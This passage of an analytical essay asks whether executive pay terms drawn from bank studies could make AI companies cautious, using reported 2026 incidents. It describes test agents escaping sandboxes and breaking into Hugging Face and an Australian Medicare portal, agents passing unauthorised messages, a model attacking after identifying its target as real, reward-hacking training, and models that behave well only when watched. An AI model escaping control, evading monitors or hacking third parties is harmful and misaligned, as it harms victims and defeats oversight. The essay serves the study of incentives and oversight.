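Good intentions also don't protect against mistakes about the size of the risk. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that the most optimistic person can decide for everybody even when all of them want the same good outcome. Suppose that each executive judges a release with some random error, and that the release would do harm equal to one standard deviation of that error. A single executive would mistake it for a good idea 16% of the time. With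 five executives whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes that mistake is

1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%

Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people in this position share their evidence, defer to the group, or discount their own optimism because others have held back. To bring the risk back down to 16%, each of the five would have to approve the bad release only 3.4% of the time.

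AI companies are badly placed to do this, because they keep many of their test results from each other. Their leaders are also self-selected. Amodei wrote that he once faced a "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", and people who decided against it don't run AI companies. The curse can also work in the other direction. If any one of the five could block a release, the most pessimistic would decide for everybody, and the world might lose a model worth having.

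### Acts that would be hard to fake

An act is evidence of conviction only if an executive without conviction would be less likely to do it. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an executive is sincere. If a sincere executive would postpone a listing in 60% of cases and an insincere one in 50%, a postponement should raise your estimate only to about 55%. An act that is four times as likely from a sincere executive as from an insincere one should raise it to 80%.

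Outsiders also have to be able to verify the delay. Tech Trenches complained that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new one, but accepted that something had probably moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The new evaluators could show whether the date had moved if the company let them publish both dates. The delay's cost to Anthropic is also uncertain. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy the stock that day.

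Giving up control would be stronger evidence of commitment to the mission than giving up money. Someone who wanted power or a place in history would happily give away billions and keep voting control. Anthropic's founders control the company through a special class of share, but this proves little either way, because a sincere founder might well keep such shares to protect the mission from investors. If they gave independent evaluators a veto over new models, however, they would give up control that an ambitious person badly wants.

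A founder could also use a pay contract to show that she means what she says. She could pledge a large part of her shares to a trust and agree to forfeit them if the company trained a model beyond an agreed limit without outside approval. The more certain she was that she would respect the limit, the less she would expect to lose. An executive who expected to break it would refuse to sign. Bénabou and Tirole's worry about distrust is weaker here because she would be offering the penalty herself.

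Amodei has written that if Anthropic came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". As an easier first step, he could publish, before training the next model, the test results that would convince him that it could not, and let the evaluators report whether they had occurred.

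## What bank pay shows about money at risk and caution

A founder who pledges her shares to a trust assumes that people with more to lose take more care. Economists have tested this assumption mostly on banks. Large American banks publish what their top executives earn and own, and so many lost money at once in 2008 that researchers could compare cautious banks with reckless ones.

### Bank chiefs who kept their shares

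Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied the chief executives of 95 American banks. They compared what each one owned at the end of 2006 with the return on the bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008. The median chief executive had $35.6 million in the bank's shares and options, and a typical holding was worth about eight years' pay.

Banks whose chief executives had the largest stakes did worse in the crisis, the opposite of what we would expect if having more to lose made executives careful. The stake here is the number of dollars a chief executive gained when the share price rose by 1%. A stake one standard deviation larger, or roughly five times as large, went with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity 10.5 points lower. The percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned had no clear relation to the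 share return. Neither did options or large cash bonuses, the two kinds of pay that critics blamed most, once the comparison allowed for differences such as the bank's size.

The chief executives also lost an average of $31.5 million on their bank shares by the end of 2008, about half of what the shares had been worth. The median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters of the executives reported no share sales during the crisis, and a search of the official filings found none who had bought protection against a fall in the price. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that the executives had taken risks they believed would benefit shareholders, and had not expected those risks to turn out so badly.

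This doesn't prove that large stakes make bankers reckless. A bank that gambled successfully on mortgages until 2006 would have had a high share price by then, making its chief executive's stake look large. The study controlled for the share return in 2006, but the boom began earlier. The study also covers only one crisis, and a sensible risk can turn out badly once. Still, the result fits the break-even arithmetic, in which extra shares did not make the executive with $24 billion more careful.

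### What the executives had already sold

In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) followed the top five executives at each of two investment banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, from 2000 until the banks collapsed in 2008. Bear Stearns's chief executive, James Cayne, got $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million at their peak, and Lehman's Richard Fuld had a paper loss of $931 million. But the executives had been collecting bonuses and selling shares for years before the collapse.

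| Top five executives, in January 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value left after the collapse | $29 million | nothing |
| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of their holdings at the start | $798 million | $601 million |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

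Neither bank took back any of the bonuses. Shareholders who kept their stock from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money, while the executives made a large net gain.

Both studies can be right because their calculations start at different dates. Cayne and Fuld had the two largest stakes in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample, and they lost nearly all of them after the end of 2006, but they still made money over the whole period from 2000. Which date matters depends on the decision. In 2007 both men still had a fortune to lose, so an executive in their position had a strong reason to keep the bank from failing. But an executive deciding in 2003 how far to expand into mortgages could expect to sell a lot of shares before any trouble came.

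Suppose a risky strategy doubles a bank's share price for several years and is then certain to ruin the bank, while a safe strategy would leave the price unchanged. An executive who sells more than half her shares at the doubled price ends up richer than if the bank had played safe. The executive teams at Bear Stearns and Lehman sold about 55% of their shares before 2008, where the total is the shares they sold plus those they still held at the end. This figure excludes one executive at each bank who had left by then. The banks' share prices had roughly quadrupled by January 2007, although some of that rise would have happened anyway.

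They managed this even though both banks made executives wait five years before selling the shares they received as pay. Lehman also granted options, which executives could usually exercise within about a year. A five-year wait keeps a new executive from selling any of these shares for five years, but these executives had served long enough that an older award became free to sell every year.

The two teams of researchers disagree less than they seem to about what caused the risk-taking. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not see the collapse coming, since they would otherwise have sold everything. They argue only that the executives had an incentive to accept too high a chance of a later disaster, and they don't claim to have shown that the incentive changed any decision.

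In *Managerial Myopia and the Mortgage Meltdown* (2018), Adam Kolasinski and Nan Yang found that financial firms whose chief executives could sell more of their shares and options sooner had more exposure to subprime mortgages and were more likely to get into financial distress. So how soon an executive can sell may matter more than how much she owns. This is a correlation, and a board planning to take risks might also let its chief executive sell sooner. But the evidence fits the view that pay contributed to the failures of Bear Stearns and Lehman better than the view that pay played no part.

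The two explanations suggest different remedies for AI companies. If bank executives took risks because they could sell their shares before the losses came, longer holding periods would help. If they failed to see the danger, a larger penalty would do little. An executive who puts the chance of a disaster at one in 100,000 expects to lose $10,000 from a $1 billion penalty, whatever the real chance is.

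### Why a bank's owners may want too much risk

After the crisis, many politicians tried to align executives' interests with those of shareholders. They required banks that took government money to pay bonuses in restricted shares, and gave shareholders a vote on pay. In *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (2010), Bebchuk and Spamann argued that this could make the problem worse, because a bank's shareholders gain from risks that hurt everyone else with a stake in it.

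A draft of that paper, attached to Bebchuk (2009), *Written Testimony Submitted by Professor Lucian A. Bebchuk*, gives an example. A bank has $100 in assets, $90 from depositors and $10 from shareholders. It can take a gamble with an even chance of losing $20 or gaining X. For everyone together, the gamble is worth taking only if X is more than $20. But if it fails, the shareholders lose only their $10, and the depositors, or the government that insures them, lose the other $10. The shareholders therefore profit on average whenever X is more than $10.

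They may also prefer a larger disaster to a smaller one. Suppose one strategy has a 90% chance of gaining $2 and a 10% chance of losing $10, while another has a 90% chance of gaining $3 and a 10% chance of losing $50. For everyone together, the expected results are

0.9 × $2 − 0.1 × $10 = $0.80

0.9 × $3 − 0.1 × $50 = −$2.30

The shareholders lose $10 whichever strategy fails, so the extra $40 of damage makes no difference to them. They therefore expect to make $1.70 from the second strategy and only $0.80 from the first.

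This is the judgment-proof problem again, but borrowing makes it far worse in a bank than in most companies. At the largest American banks, the parent company also borrows, which adds to the problem. In another version of the example, bondholders of the bank and its parent provide $6 of the $10, which leaves $4 for the parent's shareholders. An executive with shares in the parent is indifferent to any loss beyond $4, and stock options would distort her choice further.

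Bebchuk and Spamann proposed paying a bank executive a fixed percentage of the combined value of the bank's ordinary shares, preferred shares and bonds, rather than of the ordinary shares alone. Bonuses based on accounting figures would also depend on broader measures than earnings per share. Since the value of the shares and bonds doesn't reflect potential losses to the government, which may have to rescue the bank, they also suggested adjusting pay based on the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. That price rises when investors think a failure is more likely.

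The effect on the executive's choice is easy to calculate for the gamble with an even chance of losing $20:

| What her pay depends on | Smallest gain for which she would gamble |
|---|---|
| Shares in the parent company | $4 |
| All the shares and bonds | $10 |
| All the shares and bonds, and the government's losses | $20 |

Bebchuk and Spamann also wanted regulators to consider pay when deciding how closely to supervise a bank and how much capital it needs. In his testimony, Bebchuk opposed extending government control of pay terms to ordinary companies, where he wanted only to strengthen shareholders' rights. He made an exception for banks because their failures impose costs on the government and the economy that shareholders do not bear. His reason for that exception also applies to AI companies.

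### Making the executive a lender

An executive with a company pension is one of the company's creditors. Economists call the money it owes her "inside debt", and Alex Edmans and Qi Liu made the main theoretical case for paying executives this way in *Inside Debt* (2011). Earlier economists had suggested a bonus that the executive loses if the company goes bankrupt. Edmans and Liu preferred debt because its value also depends on how much creditors recover. If the company owes her $10 million and creditors recover 60 cents on the dollar, she gets $6 million, and if they recover ten cents, she gets $1 million. Debt therefore gives her a reason to limit the damage even when she can no longer prevent the bankruptcy, while a bonus that she loses in any bankruptcy does not.

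Edmans and Liu found that an executive should normally hold a larger percentage of her company's shares than of its debt, because shares do more to encourage hard work. If she held the same percentage of each, she would gain nothing by moving value from lenders to shareholders, but this is usually inefficient. In an article for City AM, Edmans argued that the alternatives to inside debt have drawbacks. Lenders can limit how much a company invests, but such limits block good projects along with bad ones, and capping the executive's shares would weaken her motive to work.

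Inside debt was more common than economists had realised. New disclosure rules in 2007 showed that some American chief executives held more debt in their companies than shares, according to the summary of the paper that Small (2010) posted for a Harvard Law School forum. Chenyang Wei and David Yermack found that when these disclosures revealed that a chief executive had a large pension or deferred pay, the company's bonds rose in price and its shares fell. Investors apparently expected these executives to be cautious, and shareholders' dislike of that caution helps to explain why the boards they elect rarely adopt inside debt as a safety measure.

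Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal (2015) tested the theory on 371 American bank holding companies. Banks whose chief executives held more debt relative to shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default and performed better during the crisis. This is the best evidence that the form of a banker's pay matters, and it contrasts with the failure of large shareholdings to protect banks. But the banks chose their own pay terms, so the pay may not have caused the difference. A bank might both offer its chief executive a generous pension and avoid subprime mortgages because its directors are cautious.

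For inside debt to make executives cautious, they must also stand to lose it if the company fails. *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts*, a study of lending to companies, found that lenders charged less interest when the executive could collect her deferred pay only after the loan was due to be repaid. If she can withdraw it earlier, she may get her money out before the lenders get theirs. Many deferred-pay plans also let executives choose how to invest the money. *Abandon ship* found that American executives have a reason to move it into assets less closely tied to the company's shares when times are bad, and that those who do so take more risk.

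If an AI company keeps an executive's pay in a trust that holds government bonds, there is still something to take from her after a catastrophe. But she would no longer fear ordinary bankruptcy, as she would with a pension that the company might default on. To preserve that fear, the contract would have to make her forfeit the money in bankruptcy too.

### What happened when governments changed the rules

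A change in the law is a better test than a comparison of pay packages, because banks did not choose it. Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna (2021) examined the British pay code that followed the financial crisis and required large banks to defer bonuses. They found that, compared with other firms, British banks became less risky and added less risk to the financial system as a whole. More of their chief executives also left without being forced out. But regulators tightened many other bank rules in those years, so the effects of the pay code are hard to isolate.

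The European Union went further in 2014 and capped bankers' bonuses at the amount of their salary, or twice that if shareholders agreed. Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner (2023) found that banks made up for the cap by raising fixed pay. They found no reduction in the banks' risk, though they called this evidence only suggestive. A bonus cap differs from deferral and can work against it by leaving less pay to defer.

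There is much less evidence on malus and clawback, which banks have seldom used against their most senior people. Qun Harris and colleagues at the Bank of England (2018) tested malus in a laboratory, where volunteers chose between more and less risky projects. The threat of losing their bonus made them more cautious, but the effect weakened or disappeared when they got a bonus only for reaching a target, including one that depended on how well others did. Volunteers playing for small sums are a poor guide to how billionaires behave, but the result suggests that malus might be less effective at AI companies, whose executives care a great deal about being ahead of their rivals.

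Sepe and Whitehead (2015), in *Paying for Risk*, thought the reforms addressed the wrong problem. In their view, regulators assumed that chief executives had failed to supervise risk-taking employees, and tried to fix this through executive pay. Bebchuk and Spamann had defended the focus on senior managers on the grounds that these managers set the pay of everyone below them. The 2008 figures give little support to either position. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no relation between a bank's results and the incentives of the four best-paid executives under the chief, but they had no data on traders or mortgage salespeople.

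The most convincing evidence that personal losses make bankers careful is much older and concerns liability, not pay. In the nineteenth century, shareholders in an American national bank, including its managers, could be required to put in more money if it failed. Several New England states changed their marriage laws so that creditors could no longer take a wife's property to pay her husband's debts. This protected part of the household's wealth for bankers who married after the change but not for those who had married before. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran (2021) found that banks run by the protected men borrowed more, broke more lending rules and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest where the wife was rich.

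During the Great Depression, some states similarly made shareholders pay extra after a bank failed, while others gave them limited liability. Felipe Aldunate and colleagues compared about 4,200 state banks in neighbouring states with different rules. Banks whose shareholders had limited liability got into distress 29% more often.

These results are hard to explain by the bankers' character, because the bankers did not choose their state's marriage law to suit their lending. The results suggest that people respond to possible losses beyond their shares. Extra liability and debt-like pay both add only to what an executive can lose, and debt-like pay has a better record in 2008 than shares do. But the 29% difference is modest, and banks in the stricter states still failed in large numbers, even though their owners stood to lose more than they had invested.

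### From bank losses to AI harms

An AI company could borrow from banking by stopping executives from selling shares soon after they receive them, paying part of their bonuses as debt, and preventing them from withdrawing or hedging that debt. The evidence gives some reason to think these terms would help with harms that the company survives and pays for. They would work best against harms that, like bad loans, happen often enough for a board to notice and can be counted in dollars.

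Bebchuk and Spamann's proposal would be much less effective outside banking. In a bank, depositors and bondholders bear most of the losses that shareholders escape, so paying an executive partly in bonds gives her a reason to consider a large part of the harm. The people who might die in an engineered pandemic that an AI company helped to cause are not its lenders, so paying its chief executive in bonds would not expose her to the harm they suffer. Suppose that the company worth $1.5 trillion also has $100 billion of bonds, and that its chief executive owns 1.6% of its shares and of its bonds. A catastrophe that made the shares and bonds worthless would cost her $25.6 billion instead of $24 billion, and her break-even probability for the early release would fall only from 9.1% to 8.6%.

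Nobody could run the same tests on catastrophes either. Suppose that five AI companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that a new pay rule halves it. The chance that ten years pass without a catastrophe is then

0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

with the rule, and 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% without it. A quiet decade would be the likeliest outcome in both cases, and it would tell a regulator very little about whether the rule had worked. Researchers learned something about bankers because hundreds of banks lost money in the same few years and most of the world's institutions survived to publish the figures.

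Using a market price to charge executives early might still work at AI companies. Banks have credit default swaps, and an AI company could pay part of a bonus in catastrophe bonds. Ignoring interest, a bond that repays $1 billion after ten years unless there has been a catastrophe is worth about $904 million if investors see a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and about $817 million if they see a 2% chance. An executive who held the bond would lose $87 million as soon as investors decided that her company had doubled the danger, even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

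That is far less than the $2.4 billion she would gain from the early release, and it depends on investors noticing the danger. If investors became more afraid of extinction, the bond would not lose value relative to an ordinary government bond, because neither would pay anyone after an extinction.

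## Whether AI failures give warnings that can be charged for

A catastrophe bond loses value before a catastrophe only if investors notice the danger, and they mostly notice it when something goes wrong. Charges to an executive's pay, punitive damages and public disgrace also require an event that people survive. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence on whether AI systems that could cause a catastrophe cause smaller harms first.

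### Three sets of break-ins

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 secrets, such as login credentials, stored in OpenAI's own systems.

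Hugging Face contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security alert came three days later. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and told the public the next day, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

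An earlier break-in took longer to come to light. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next using emails released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. It told the responsible agency on 10 September by writing to an inbox for public tip-offs, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had publicly criticised the company by 24 September, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

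Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for similar incidents because of OpenAI's announcement. It found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations since April, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the break-ins.

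| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 11–13 July | 19 June | From April |
| Who found it | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later review | Anthropic, in a later review |
| Delay before disclosure | 5 days (Hugging Face), 10 days (OpenAI) | 83 days to the agency, up to 97 to the public | 3 to 4 months for the earliest, 6 days after discovery |
| Measurable harm | Code run on 41 servers, four private repositories copied | Some internal files read | Several hundred rows of data exposed, malicious code run on 15 systems |
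| Effect on an executive's pay or post | None found | None found | None found |

The harm in the Medicare case is disputed. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling* reported that the agent had retrieved some. According to both accounts, the agent reached no individual medical records.

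Several executives left OpenAI in 2026, but the reports of their departures do not give the incidents as a reason. The closest case is Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported his exit on 12 July, eight days before OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va* (2026) placed his departure during a reorganisation that merged the safety teams with research.

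### What a pay formula would have charged

Suppose OpenAI's chief executive had the $100 million trust fund from the earlier example. A panel might have cut it by 25% for the Hugging Face incident, because the agents evaded their overseers' controls, and then cut the remainder by 10% for the Medicare incident, which it would have classed as an accident. Together, the cuts would have cost him $32.5 million. If the panel thought that Hugging Face's quick response had prevented something much worse, the first cut would have been 50%, and his total loss would have been $55 million.

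Three accidents at 10% each would have cost Anthropic's chief executive $27.1 million, nearly as much as the lower figure for OpenAI. But a misconfiguration let Anthropic's models out, whereas OpenAI's had to break through safeguards. Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to give the model the goals its developer intended. If a panel agreed, it might treat the misconfiguration as one event and charge $10 million. But it might disagree, because one of the models kept attacking after identifying its target as real.

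The formula would also have penalized Anthropic for conducting the review, because without it the incidents might have stayed hidden and the fund intact. Suppose a chief executive suspects that such incidents have happened and thinks there is a one in ten chance that an outsider will uncover them. If she doesn't order a review, the expected charge is $2.7 million, so she has a financial reason to order one only if the charge for incidents the company reports itself is lower than that.

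Australia is considering a similar discount. Its government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident, including one to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Companies that report in time should get some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

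A charge based only on damage would have been tiny. The companies' accounts of the Hugging Face break-in give no dollar figure, but suppose it cost $10 million to investigate and repair. The executive with 1.6% of a $1.5 trillion company would bear $160,000 of that, from a fortune of $24 billion. People saw a far larger danger in the event. Amodei took it as a sign that a swarm of agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In its prospectus, Anthropic cites the recent incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic also warns there that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

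Hanson's formula multiplies the damage when an event resembles the worst case. If the monitoring counts as negligent, the $10 million break-in meets at least four of his eight conditions, and the charge would be $891 million. The agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure. If a jury decided this amounted to fighting their owner for control, the charge would be almost $2.7 billion.

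The right charge depends on how many warning events there are for each catastrophe. If a $5 trillion catastrophe happens once for every 500 warning events, the charge that covers its cost in advance is

$5,000 billion / 500 = $10 billion per event

| Warning events per catastrophe | Charge per event | Share borne by the executive with 1.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1 trillion | $16 billion |
| 500 | $10 billion | $160 million |
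| 50,000 | $100 million | $1.6 million |

Weil's formula avoids counting events by having a jury estimate the probability of catastrophe directly, but the jury's estimate would be just as uncertain. A modest charge per warning is enough if warnings are common, but if they are very rare, the charge would have to be so large that a company could not afford more than one.

### What the incidents cost the companies

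The incidents were expensive even without a pay formula. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and put its largest planned run on hold, which it said came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". It later paused some training and testing of its most capable models and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. It also halted some training for a time, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

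Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) also mentioned a Federal Trade Commission investigation, though that inquiry covers other AI companies and reportedly began before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to Australian members of parliament. Australian police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese called the hack minor, and Head Topics expected no consequences for OpenAI. The criminal offence that Australia is considering, like the American bills, would apply to later incidents.

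A delay can cost an executive more than a pay formula would. If a pause takes 1% off the value of a $1.5 trillion company, an executive who owns 1.6% of it loses $240 million, several times what the trust fund would have taken. But she loses that money only if she chooses to respond to the warning by pausing, so the loss discourages caution. A charge for the incident itself would instead give her a reason to prevent it.

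Anthropic's revenue grew very fast over the same months, to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Mowshowitz cited a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, up 45% from the second. These figures imply that revenue had grown by nearly 150% in the second quarter, so growth slowed sharply in the third, when the company disclosed its break-ins. OpenAI is still private, and press reports of its revenue rely on unnamed sources.

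We can't tell from this whether customers cared about the break-ins. Growth of 150% a quarter could not have lasted anyway, and Anthropic disclosed its incidents a month into the third quarter. Revenue might have risen faster without the incidents. Customers who did care also had few alternatives, because Meta reported a similar incident, as Axios noted. A better test would compare the same customers' spending on companies with and without incidents, preferably after their current contracts end.

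Ordinary financial news affected Anthropic's value. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* cites a Reuters report that some investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week after it shared financial details with them. An executive who owned 1.6% of the company would have lost $8 billion on paper, about 250 times the $32.5 million that the trust fund would have taken for OpenAI's two incidents.

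### Why the worst failures might start small

Warnings also preceded the Hugging Face break-in. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared system not meant for messages. By the end of the month, agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team had seen some of this. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared system. The security team repaired it without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed.

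The attack on Hugging Face's servers began a week later. OpenAI accepted that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signals. The people who handled the crash did not know about the message board, so an executive may not have known either. A charge for near misses would have given her a reason to make sure that such news reached her, but it might also have given her staff a reason to describe the next alert as harmless.

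The July incident fits fairly well with Hanson's expectation that many near misses would come before any disaster. The agents interfered with each other's work, some refused to take part, and many wrote down their plans in plain language. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run, so it could have measured the problem before the attack. OpenAI's announcement also led to Anthropic's review, so one warning can lead companies to find others.

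### Why they might not

Weil conceded that his scheme fails against a power-seeking system that behaves well until it is strong enough to win. The incidents of 2026 are weak evidence against this possibility, because the systems involved mostly did not hide what they were doing. Less capable systems like these would fail visibly whether or not more capable ones would hide their failures.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the most dangerous systems would give warnings. Suppose also that you would expect incidents like those of 2026 with a probability of 90% if they would and 80% if they would not. Seeing those incidents should then raise your estimate from 50% to only 53%.

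A warning event also has to share causes with the catastrophe. A test environment connected to the internet by mistake is easy to fix, but the fix does nothing about a model that seeks power. A terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen may succeed at the first attempt, and we learn little about that danger from a test agent that hacks a website. OpenAI's incident is more informative than Anthropic's because OpenAI traced it partly to training that had rewarded agents for cheating, a fault that could carry over into a more capable system.

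Even the clumsy failures of 2026 mostly went unnoticed at first. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the Medicare break-in, and Anthropic took about three months or more to find its earliest incident. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had contained it and the FBI knew about it. A board cannot cut an executive's pay over a warning nobody has noticed. But both companies found old incidents by searching their records, so a board could cut pay later if the records are complete and the executive still has pay to lose.

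One of Anthropic's results fits both views. Its newest model stopped attacking after identifying its target as real, while an older one carried on. Newer models may behave better, as Anthropic cautiously suggested. But a model that can tell a real target from a test could behave well only when the stakes seem real or someone seems to be watching. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

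If only some catastrophes come with warnings, the charge still has some use. Suppose half the risk comes from failures that give warnings and half from failures that don't. A board could double every charge so that the total matched the whole risk. The executive would then work harder to prevent the failures that give warnings, but she would still have no financial reason to prevent the others unless the same precautions worked for both.

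### Evidence that would decide it

The simplest evidence would be a full record of incidents. For each serious incident, researchers could check whether smaller ones with the same cause came first, how much earlier they happened, and whether anyone noticed them. So far there are too few incidents for this. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

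Companies also control what is recorded about their failures. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at the start of October for mishandling sensitive information. They had allegedly shared some of it with an outside safety organisation that was helping to analyse the company's models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Yeni Şafak. OpenAI said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers warned that other staff might now be afraid to speak. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argued that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. OpenAI had introduced a framework for publishing examples of misaligned behaviour before the dismissals, but Australia's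 proposed deadline would be stronger because the company could not choose when to report.

A full record would still omit failures that a model had hidden. To estimate how many are missed, researchers can train a model to conceal a dangerous habit and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. If auditors find nine habits in ten in today's models but only five in ten in more capable ones, warnings are becoming less reliable as they matter more. If the success rate holds steady or rises, Hanson's view becomes more plausible. The test is imperfect because a planted habit may be easier to find than one a model developed by itself.

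Researchers can also compare how models behave when the models believe they are being watched and when they don't. Much of this evidence currently comes from the reasoning models write as they work. OpenAI said that if its current system for monitoring this reasoning had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The dismissed researchers called on OpenAI to keep its models' behaviour open to such monitoring, and the company agreed that this needs an industry-wide commitment.

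If companies build models whose reasoning people can't read, a fall in reported incidents will be hard to interpret. The models may have become safer, the companies may have stopped looking for failures, or the models may have learned to hide them. A pay formula that counts only reported incidents would reward the executive equally in all three cases.
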